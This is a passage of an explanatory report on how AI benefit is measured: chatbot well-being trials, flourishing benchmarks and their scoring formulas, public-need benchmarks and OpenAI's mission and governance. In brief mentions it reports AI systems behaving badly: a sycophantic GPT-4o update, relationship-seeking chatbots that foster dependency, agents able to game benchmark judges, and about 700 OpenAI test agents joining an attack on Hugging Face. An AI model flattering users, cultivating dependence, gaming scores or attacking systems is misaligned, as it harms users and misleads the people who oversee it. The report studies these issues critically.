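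Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked).

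On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

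People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and had somewhat better outcomes for the same amount of use. Across the whole study, however, longer use was associated with worse outcomes. A company that saw only its usage figures therefore could not tell whether a rise came from a better product or from lonelier customers.

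A larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), measured both approval and well-being in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, humorous and inclined to talk about itself as a friend would. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five levels.

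In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more often intended to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, their emotional health was no different (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), nor was their social health. A company that released the version rated most engaging in a first conversation would have chosen one that had no measurable effect on its users' emotional or social health and made it harder for them to leave.

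Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of individual participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. People who discussed personal and emotional matters liked the chatbot more at first than people who discussed politics, but ended the month in slightly worse emotional health.

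The study lasted only a month and used an open model from 2024, and most participants were not in difficulty. Its results are evidence that approval can rise without any benefit, not that popular chatbots generally harm people. Smaller trials are consistent with this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming.

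The latest research is less reassuring about long-term use of AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, because users interact less with other humans. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites a study in which people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot for company, and those who did had lower well-being. Lonely people may choose companions, companions may make people lonelier, or both. Only longer randomised trials could show how much each contributes.

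### The case for trusting users' choices

A Facebook employee put the opposing view this way in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Adults know their own circumstances, and nobody forces them to open ChatGPT. If hundreds of millions of people return every week, they presumably get something from it, and a company that decides they are mistaken is replacing their values with its own. OpenAI conceded part of this even as it withdrew its update, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

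Laukkonen and colleagues use "technocratic imposition" for cases where somebody other than the user sets the system's goals. OpenAI had to choose some default, so withdrawing a model that test users liked was no more of an imposition than keeping it would have been. Users also had not consented to flattery. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up is judging one answer and may not know that the click will influence how frankly the model speaks to everyone else.

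Conlon and Schwardmann's results support the defenders of choice, since people got useful information out of slanted advice and did not ask for more flattery. Kirk and colleagues' results count against the defenders, because people's desire to continue grew as their enjoyment faded. The objection to paternalism also applies only to what people do to themselves. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel doesn't get to rate the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to one that challenged them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people report acting on a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, so the advice may well affect others.

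Three kinds of evidence could help to show whether continued use reflects real value:

- *Choices on reflection.* A company could ask users a month later whether they still endorse advice they once liked. If most thumbs-ups survive, approval is a better proxy than the April 2025 episode suggests. The check is imperfect, because a man who quit his job on bad advice may never find out what better advice would have done for him.
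- *Long-term outcomes.* Researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot and others none, and follow both groups for a year or more. This would remedy the main gap in Fang and colleagues' study.
- *Willingness to give the product up.* Suppose a woman wants £30 to go without her chatbot for a month. She takes the money, and afterwards would accept £10 to do it again. Much of her attachment was probably habit. If she still wants £30, that is better evidence of value than any number of daily visits.

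The price people would demand to give something up is harder to interpret for a social network. A student might demand a lot of money to quit Facebook on her own, because all her friends arrange their parties there, and still prefer that everybody quit. Researchers would have to ask people both about quitting alone and about everyone quitting together.

Users' considered judgements may also conflict with measured outcomes such as loneliness. A widower could be somewhat lonelier after a year with an AI companion and still say, after careful thought, that he is glad to have it. More data would not resolve his case, because the question is whether his judgement or his loneliness score should count for more. This question need not arise for most users, since companies currently rely on clicks, which measure neither.

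Approval is more useful for finding faults than for proving benefit. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate complaints without training a model to avoid them. A foundation has less reason to use approval. Every company that sells a chatbot already tries to make people like it, so a high rating does not distinguish beneficial research from other product development. The foundation could do more by paying for year-long trials with a control group that does not use chatbots, which might show that a company's most popular features do not benefit its customers.

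## Direct measures of human flourishing and public need

Several groups now want to measure benefit directly instead of inferring it from clicks and ratings. Some start from flourishing, which means a person's life going well in several respects, such as health, relationships, meaning and character. Others start from a public need, such as hunger, and work out what AI would have to do about it. So far, most of their published results concern what models write rather than how it affects the people who read it.

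### The case for measuring more than harm

In "Positive Alignment", Laukkonen and colleagues call most existing alignment work "negative" because it tries to prevent bad behaviour without defining good behaviour. Positive alignment would keep the safety limits and add the goal of actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. They compare alignment research to psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century. A questionnaire that diagnoses depression cannot show that someone it finds free of depression has a good life.

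They make four complaints about an approach based on safety alone:

- *It sets a floor but no ceiling.* A model can obey every safety rule and still fall short in ways that do subtle harm over years of use.
- *Preferences differ from well-being.* Training on people's ratings can favour flattery over truth and quick answers over understanding.
- *Its values are hidden.* Hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to help build a bomb. But the same model may help somebody run a factory farm more efficiently, and calling this safe conceals a judgement about animals.
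- *It does not scale.* As AI systems act in more settings, nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

The first complaint is hard to dispute. The second is really about preference training, which developers use to make models helpful as well as safe. The third applies even more to positive alignment, since any account of flourishing contains more values than a rule against bombs, although Laukkonen and colleagues want people to debate those values openly. The fourth depends on whether a model trained towards good character behaves well where no rule exists. Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" offers some support, because training a model to give ethical advice improved its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But that experiment measured misbehaviour, not whether good advice improved anyone's life.

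Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish between a model's moral competence and its effect on people, both of which researchers could measure. MoReBench, for example, tests competence by using experts' checklists to judge how a model reasons under five ethical frameworks, without requiring one correct answer. Measuring the effect on people includes checking whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. A good result on competence is little evidence of a good effect on people.

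Effects on people take years to appear, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest short-term markers. Three come from self-determination theory in psychology: autonomy (feeling in charge of one's choices), competence (feeling able to do things) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Another is success that builds skill, where a person finishes a task with help, such as drawing up a household budget, and can later do it alone.

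| Assistant | Finished a budget with help | Finished the next one alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 65% |

A company that counted completed tasks would choose A, but B scores higher on the skill marker. The second budget is also hard to fake, whereas an assistant could make people feel competent just by praising them. Still, someone who hates budgeting and expects to always have an assistant might reasonably prefer A. Laukkonen and colleagues do not show that any of these markers predicts how people fare years later. Testing that would require at least one of the long studies that the markers are meant to replace.

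### What the Flourishing AI Benchmark contains

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is the most developed attempt to score flourishing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 28 models. Gloo, a Colorado company that sells technology to churches and ministries, directed the research. According to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (2025), Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, leads Gloo.

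Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He chose happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. The sixth, financial stability, helps people sustain the other five. He regarded a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, rather than a component of it.

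Hilliard and colleagues nonetheless added faith as the seventh dimension, partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. That is evidence that faith contributes to flourishing, but not that it is part of flourishing. By the same reasoning, work and education would also count as dimensions. Their better argument is that for many religious people, communion with God is central to what flourishing means. This is a good reason to include faith when advising those people, but not when advising everyone.

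The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Most have a fixed answer, and these came largely from existing tests.

| Dimension | Main source of fixed-answer questions | Average score of the 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Quizzes on personal finance and economics | 81 |
| Health | MMLU: anatomy, medicine, nutrition | 72 |
| Relationships | MMLU: sociology; a family therapists' practice exam | 67 |
| Happiness | A language model, working from a paper by VanderWeele | 65 |
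| Character | MMLU: moral scenarios | 58 |
| Meaning | MMLU: philosophy | 56 |
| Faith | MMLU: world religions | 35 |

MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, supplies about 60% of the questions. In one, the model has to pick the hormone that links obesity to endometrial cancer. A correct answer shows medical knowledge, whether or not anyone's health improves, so undirected research would raise this part of the score. Developers have also had years to train on MMLU, deliberately or by accident. The character questions have a narrower problem, since they rely on "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020" to determine what is clearly wrong.

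The remaining questions resemble what a user might type, such as "Is it better to pay off debt or save money?" Other language models judge the answers. Each one acts as an expert in one dimension and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the response. An answer earns 3 points for referring to any principle of the dimension, 4 for agreeing with at least half of the principles, and 2 for unusual compassion. It loses 100 if it promotes harmful behaviour. The team multiplies the total by 100/32.5 to get a score out of 100, and counts anything negative as zero. But the positive weights in the published list add up to only 30.25, so a perfect answer would score about 93, barely above the team's target of 90.

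Judges for the other dimensions also score an answer if they consider it relevant. If an answer about retirement savings mentions discussing the plan with one's family, the relationships judge scores it too. This allows for the fact that money troubles can damage a marriage, but it also gives developers an easy way to raise the score. A model could add one sentence about family and another about prayer without improving its advice on savings. Gloo has published all its judging questions, but only a small sample of the benchmark questions. The agents that improved safety scores for Chen and colleagues could probably use the judging questions to raise scores on this benchmark easily.

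One item on the list gives a model credit for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with the dimension. On the faith dimension, a model would get this credit for steering a doubter towards religion. Another item, with the same weight, gives credit for sensitivity to different values and backgrounds, so a model would have to be both persuasive and tactful to earn both points.

### How the average builds in a value judgement

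The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions, which is the seventh root of their product. For OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models, it is

(87 × 79 × 43 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/7) ≈ 71.6

where 43 is the score for faith and 88 the score for finances. Hilliard and colleagues chose it for the same reason as Chen and colleagues, to penalise weakness in any one part. An ordinary average would have given 73.4. Leaving out faith would have given 78.0, so the decision to include faith cost o3 over six points, while the choice of average cost it less than two.

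The type of average matters more when one score is very low. For example, one adviser might score 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh, while another scores 70 on all seven.

| Adviser | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on six dimensions, 20 on one | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| 70 on all seven | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The geometric mean reverses the ranking whichever dimension is low. This seems fair when the low score is for finances, because bad advice about debt can make a family lose its home and can damage their health and relationships too. A low score for faith may give a devout user just as much reason to avoid the adviser, but it gives no reason to an atheist who wants help with a mortgage, and the adviser's overall score is the same for both users.

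It also determines how much a point in one dimension counts relative to a point in another. An extra point raises the total in inverse proportion to the dimension's current score. Because o3 scores 43 for faith and 88 for finances, one more point for faith would raise its total about twice as much as one more for finances. A developer optimising the score would therefore work on faith first, whatever its users needed most.

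In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Gloo's Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) say they use the geometric mean because of a "theological premise" that flourishing requires coherence across the whole of life. Many people without a religion would accept this premise too, but it is about a person's life, and a person can have a balanced life without getting every part of it from the same chatbot. For example, someone who asks an AI about money and a priest about spiritual matters loses nothing if the AI is poor at theology.

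In practice the penalty for imbalance can also be surprisingly small, because each dimension is itself a geometric mean of three parts: fixed answers, open answers, and relevant answers to other dimensions' questions. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.1 in December 2025 and June 2026. Its share of correct answers to the fixed questions on character fell from 83% to 37%, but its overall score fell only from 83 to 79. By the published formula, the collapse on character accounts for about three of those four points:

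83 × (37/83)^(1/21) ≈ 79.9

Gloo ran both tests with the same set-up and cannot fully explain why some scores changed. It suggests that the judge models may have changed without notice. That could affect the scores for open answers, but fixed answers need no judge, so the drop in the character score must have another cause.

### Changing the questions and the judges

After the first results, Gloo had a panel of specialists in theology, psychology, ethics and other fields review the questions. The panel found too many fixed-answer questions on faith and character, among other problems, and the team cut the set to 807 questions, about 57% of them open-ended. The five models that appear in both the 2025 results and Skytland and colleagues' results for the revised set each gained between 12 and 15 points, with o3 rising from 72 to 84. The average faith score rose from 35 to 79, although the two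 averages cover mostly different models. Much of the faith deficit that Gloo had presented as critical in AI evidently came from how the first version measured it.

Skytland and colleagues then had judges score 20 models from a Christian point of view, using the same questions. The average score fell from 78 to 61. The faith score fell most, from 79 to 48, and the health score fell least, from 80 to 75. One question came from a person struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer recommended forgiveness for the sake of the person's own healing and suggested a therapist. It scored lower than an answer that cited the Bible and suggested prayer and a pastor.

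The comparison clearly shows how much a flourishing score depends on whose idea of flourishing the judges apply. It is weaker evidence that models serve Christians poorly, because the person in the example never mentioned a religion, and Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that models can give explicitly Christian answers when asked. A Christian user might close much of the gap with a one-sentence instruction.

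Switching to Christian judges could change which model a church chooses. Grok 4 was joint first on the general version with 85 but scored 63 on the Christian one, where Alibaba's Qwen3 235B came first with 70. Gloo has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells AI that it describes as values-based. In its December tests, the only model that improved under the Christian judges was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with Gloo's guardrails. This does not make the scores wrong, but a church would be wise to look for a test by someone who doesn't sell a competing product.

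### From single answers to conversations and lives

Each question in Gloo's benchmark gets one answer, with no follow-up. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a study over time could show whether following a model's advice helps people flourish. A model can give sensible advice about loneliness and still lead someone to stop calling their friends because it is available every evening.

In October 2025, 80 experts from more than 40 institutions met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design better tests. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* groups their work under three headings: reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. The participants identified 26 kinds of risk and 24 kinds of opportunity, and wrote scenarios with examples of good and bad behaviour. For learning, one concern is whether AI builds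 skills or provides shortcuts that erode them. Laukkonen and colleagues have a similar marker, success that builds skill.

ImpactBench, a project that grew out of the workshop, plans to test models in long conversations with simulated users of different ages and backgrounds. Its six areas of life are the same as Gloo's, except that they leave out faith, so even groups that start from the same Harvard research disagree on what to measure. The team also plans to check AI judges against human ones, a step Hilliard and colleagues left for later. The scores in the project's public chart are simulated for demonstration and don't measure real models.

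One of ImpactBench's quality criteria is that a benchmark should distinguish better models from worse ones, and that "later models should score higher than earlier ones". This is worrying because an accurate measure of dependence would fail the criterion if newer models were more capable but encouraged more dependence. The suite would tend to keep measures that rise with general capability and so fail the third of the five tests.

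HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, a movement of technologists whose leader attended the MIT workshop and described it in the movement's *The measurement problem we can't ignore*. HumaneBench's principles include respecting users' attention, protecting their dignity and enhancing their capabilities. These are mostly standards for how a product treats people, so testers don't have to decide how much faith or money contributes to a good life. For example, they can check whether a chatbot tries to keep someone talking after they have said goodbye. However, a chatbot that passes this check could still give poor advice.

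Research on beneficial AI eventually has to study people, because simulated users have no lives to improve. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing* describes the lab's pilot survey of 1,000 people, which relates their use of AI to established measures of flourishing. Such a survey will struggle to separate cause from effect, a difficulty Fang and colleagues also had when they compared longer and shorter use.

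Longer trials would handle this better, but AI products change faster than people's lives do. Of the 20 models that Gloo tested in December 2025, only five were still available to test in June 2026. By the end of a two-year trial, the model being tested would probably no longer be available. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing a feature that many products share, as Kirk and colleagues did with a chatbot's friendliness.

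### Starting from what the public needs

Measures of flourishing start with people who already use a chatbot. In 2025, Aspen Digital, part of the non-profit Aspen Institute, started instead with what people around the world say they need. Its project, supported by the Siegel Family Endowment, compared the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals on four questions.

1. *What does the public want most?* In a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, ending hunger came first.
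2. *Which goals are furthest behind?* Hunger is among the worst. About 733 million people went hungry in 2023.
3. *Could AI help?* Aspen Digital used published evidence on each target and found a good opportunity for almost half of the goals, including hunger.
4. *Is anyone already working on it?* Of 13,592 AI projects in one database, 3.6% addressed hunger, compared with 36% for industry and infrastructure.

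Aspen Digital therefore chose food security. It planned to ask specialists what holds their work back, have them design benchmark targets with AI researchers, and later hold a public contest to build the benchmarks. The plan has no results so far, but it handles the question of whose benefit counts unusually well, because the first choice came from a large poll rather than a company or a conference.

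The weak point of this approach is turning a need into a benchmark. The small number of AI projects on hunger may reflect neglect, or hunger may mostly have causes that AI cannot fix. Aspen Digital itself attributes recent high food prices largely to conflict. A benchmark might reward models for forecasting maize harvests, and the best model might predict a shortage two months earlier than existing methods. People would eat better only if a government trusted the forecast, had money to buy grain and could move it past a front line. The forecast score would still be a proxy for reducing hunger, though it would address an important problem.

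Aspen Digital argues that impact assessments come after a system has been deployed, while benchmarks influence what researchers try to build. That is a good argument for having both, but it depends on developers paying attention to the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rarely reported for leading models.

### Measuring what people are free to do

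In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, the philosophers Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) propose a method for organisations choosing between AI systems. They build on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a life by what a person is really able to do and be. For example, a woman who never criticises her government still has freedom of speech if she could do so safely. For AI, a measure of capability therefore includes whether people could manage without an assistant, even if they choose to use one.

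Jenkins and Nericcio list 12 capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason, play, and living with others in dignity. Eleven follow Nussbaum and Sen, and Jenkins and Nericcio added the twelfth, a healthy natural environment. An organisation identifies the goals of its field, picks the capabilities that track those goals most closely, and then chooses a measure for each. The result is a "Human Impact Scorecard", which can mix numbers with written judgements. The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern University funded the work.

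In one of their cases, a hospital is choosing between two systems that check scans for diabetic eye disease. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease.

| System | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 950 |
| B | 75 | 190 |

System A catches 50 more cases but also produces 760 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra case. A hospital that buys A has decided that saving one patient from a late diagnosis is worth at least 15 unnecessary follow-ups. The scorecard shows that trade-off, whereas such trade-offs are hidden in Gloo's formula. Because "the analysis is not the decision", Jenkins and Nericcio leave the final weighing to a separate method and to people's judgement.

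Their second step is riskier because the organisation that buys a system also picks the capabilities that count. A security agency choosing face recognition for a building will think of safety, but may overlook the cleaner whom the system keeps failing to recognise, and whose dignity and job are at stake. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed, whatever an objective leaves out can end up at its lowest possible value. Jenkins and Nericcio quote an expert who thought that reliable numbers for moral concerns could go straight into a model's training objective, where such an omission would begin to do serious damage.

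### Whether many measures are better than one

Laukkonen and colleagues agree that no single score can capture flourishing. A measure of happiness may miss the value of a hard struggle, and what helps a child may not help an adult. They want models that represent several ideas of a good life, either by setting out the range of reasonable answers or by adopting a perspective the user selects. Gloo's general and Christian versions are a small example of measuring flourishing in more than one way. A Muslim or secular organisation could write its own judging questions in the same way, and nobody would have to accept a compromise between them.

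User-chosen aims could come as ready-made packages. A parent might buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity and run it on top of a general model, and anyone who disliked one package could switch to another. This choice would ease much of the worry about paternalism, but not for the child, whose parent chooses the aims. A market also tends to reward packages that people enjoy buying, which may not be the ones that benefit them.

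Finally, Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight, with communities writing their own standards and independent auditors checking whether models meet them. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow values set by the Communist Party. Some evidence suggests that the public can write such standards. In a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people drafted principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on benchmarks, though nobody measured its effect on users.

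Laukkonen and colleagues claim that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Yet they also suggest that governments could define broad flourishing outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them. The two positions are compatible only if almost everyone accepts the outcomes, such as children having enough to eat. A single shared measure works quite well for outcomes of that kind.

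Separate measures also leave some people out because each measure needs a funder. Gloo could afford a Christian benchmark because churches are its customers. People without enough food buy very little software, so a benchmark for food security depends on a donor such as the Siegel Family Endowment.

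## OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity"

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has human benefit as its legal purpose and could afford to fund almost any benchmark. Both organizations exist to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most AI developers treat benefit as an aspiration, but OpenAI's commitment is written into its founding documents and an agreement with California's attorney general. In principle, somebody could sue its directors for neglecting that commitment, but to win they would have to show what counts as neglect.

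### How the wording changed

OpenAI's founders launched it as a research laboratory in December 2015 to advance digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", without needing to make money. In its first tax filings, OpenAI repeated this goal and added three others: to help the world build safe AI, to spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, and to share its plans openly.

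In the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024. The article counts six changes, but the six versions it lists make only five. OpenAI first dropped its promise of openness, in the filing for 2018. In 2021 the mission became for OpenAI itself to build general-purpose AI. OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022. In the filing for 2024, it removed that word, the freedom from a need for financial return, and the aim of even distribution. The remaining mission was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

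Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the last change, wrote that it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI says the words "changed to serve the same goal". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the company had already promised in its 2018 Charter that AGI would benefit everyone, so the tax filing brought the mission statement closer to the Charter. For anyone trying to measure benefit, the loss of "evenly" may matter more than the loss of "safely", because "evenly" was the only word in the statement about how much each person should get.

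OpenAI has since explained the mission in several ways, each with a different substitute for benefit.

| Text | What stands in for benefit | What someone could check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax filing for 2016 | Safety, openness, even distribution | Whether OpenAI publishes its plans, and who gets to use its work | Whether using it does people good |
| Charter, 2018 | Safety, broadly shared benefits | Whether OpenAI helps a safer rival that is ahead | Everything short of AGI |
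| Principles, April 2026 | Access, empowerment, prosperity, resilience | How many people use AI, and what it costs them | How to weigh one principle against another |
| Plan, June 2026 | Scientific discovery, economic growth, access for all | Research done by AI, national output, number of users | Unpaid work, and harm to people who don't use AI |
| Statement, November 2026 | Human empowerment and control | What people can do, and whether they can overrule AI | What people use their power for |

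OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out the April principles in *Our principles*. Resilience there means society's ability to cope with risks from AI, such as new pathogens. Altman admits that the principles can conflict, and he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. That is candid, but it means that OpenAI could cite its principles to defend either a cautious or a bold decision. The principles did not replace the Charter, which OpenAI still publishes.

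In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural America in the 1920s. They judge electricity by its results, such as an increase of about 23 years in average lifespan by the end of the century, though they acknowledge that healthcare and sanitation also contributed. They set no such result for AI, so OpenAI could meet the third goal by giving everyone access, even if people lived no longer.

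The most recent version is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026. OpenAI's core belief there is that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. It gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Empowerment resembles the capabilities approach of Sen and Nussbaum, and it avoids telling people how to live. But more power for a landlord can mean less for a tenant, so a developer maximizing empowerment must decide whose power counts. Maximizing is also risky if the measure of empowerment omits something people need, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed.

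### AGI defined by work and by profit

The Charter does define one half of the mission, AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI repeated this definition to California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Researchers can roughly check whether a system meets it, as OpenAI did with its GDPval benchmark, but both the definition and the benchmark leave out unpaid work. The definition also covers only whether AGI exists, so a system could meet it while making most people worse off.

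The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed on another definition of AGI for their contract. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. The companies needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, as *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee. The profit figure gave Microsoft some protection against OpenAI's board cutting it off by declaring AGI whenever it liked.

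A profit test measures neither ability nor benefit, though it looks easier to check than "most economically valuable work". A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertising beside a mediocre chatbot. If the test counts only profits already earned, a system that outperformed people at every job would fail it for as long as OpenAI gave the system away, which might be the most beneficial thing to do with it. Counting what the system could earn would require a forecast, which accountants could not settle. Profit is also an odd test for OpenAI to use, because it once described itself as unconstrained by the need for financial return.

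Both definitions have mattered less since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for its non-profit to govern. Now Microsoft's rights include AGI, and the non-profit has no special right to govern it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman expects to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Under the old arrangement, the board could have used an announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI to keep the technology off the market, possibly forever.

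### Who can enforce the mission

The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. This duty is weak because the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about benefits and harms (Claims Journal, 2026). The stronger duties come from California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that he would not object to the restructuring. Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings secured matching conditions, listed in Delaware News (2025).

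| What OpenAI agreed to | How anyone could tell whether it complied |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Read the company's certificate of incorporation |
| A second director, besides the safety committee's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Count the directors |
| The Foundation gives Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission | Compare the dates |
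| The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | See whether the report appears |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of any model | Ask whether it has ever delayed one |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | Find out the directors' reasons |

The easiest conditions to check have the least to do with benefit. The last condition comes closest to making benefit a binding requirement, but it concerns motives. Directors who delayed a model to avoid bad publicity could say they did it for humanity. The condition is also circular, since the directors must judge safety by a mission that no longer mentions safety. The Charter partly makes up for this because long-term safety is one of its principles.

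Under the memorandum, the mission takes priority over profit only on safety and security issues. Suppose OpenAI has to choose between an office product that would earn $2 billion and a tool for rural clinics that would earn nothing. If neither is dangerous, the directors may weigh the mission against profit however they like, and the memorandum does not require them to choose the clinic tool. The mission also lacks priority in decisions about lobbying, which Not For Private Gain criticizes.

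Bonta's office can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the terms apply only to the office and OpenAI. People whom ChatGPT has harmed, or who have never had access to it, cannot enforce them. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the Foundation's control over the company. Shareholders with two thirds of the votes can also dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period.

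### What the Foundation spends

The OpenAI Foundation can also pursue the mission by giving money away. It lists three initial programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for health and resilience, without saying when it will be spent. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain calls this slow, because it is about 0.5% of a stake now worth nearly $200 billion, and a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or $10 billion, in a year. The comparison is a little harsh, since shares in a company that is not yet public are hard to sell quickly.

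Spending measures effort rather than results, but some of the Foundation's projects would be easy to test. In September it published plans for AI forecasting for small farmers. A trial could compare the harvests of farmers with and without the forecasts, and the Foundation could stop funding the project if the harvests did not differ.

The Foundation will find it harder to judge its own company. It would receive extra shares if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. If the number of shares stays the same, the company would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive the bonus. The extra shares could pay for a great deal of medical research. But the Foundation's safety committee decides whether to delay models, and Not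 For Private Gain fears that the bonus will encourage it to favour speed.

### What the courts have decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission for commercial gain. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found against him after less than two hours. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost because he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, then dismissed the case. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI acted properly, and the court never had to decide what benefits humanity. Even if Musk had sued in time, the case would probably have depended on what the founders promised and what happened to the charity's assets, which a jury can work out from emails and contracts.

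At the trial, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its questions had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best sign so far that the agreement affects decisions. But people outside OpenAI don't know what the committee was worried about, so they can't tell whether the delays did any good.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It cannot give a firmer rating because OpenAI has not disclosed what its safety committee knew. The duty binds directors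 and may not apply to the engineers who let the test continue.

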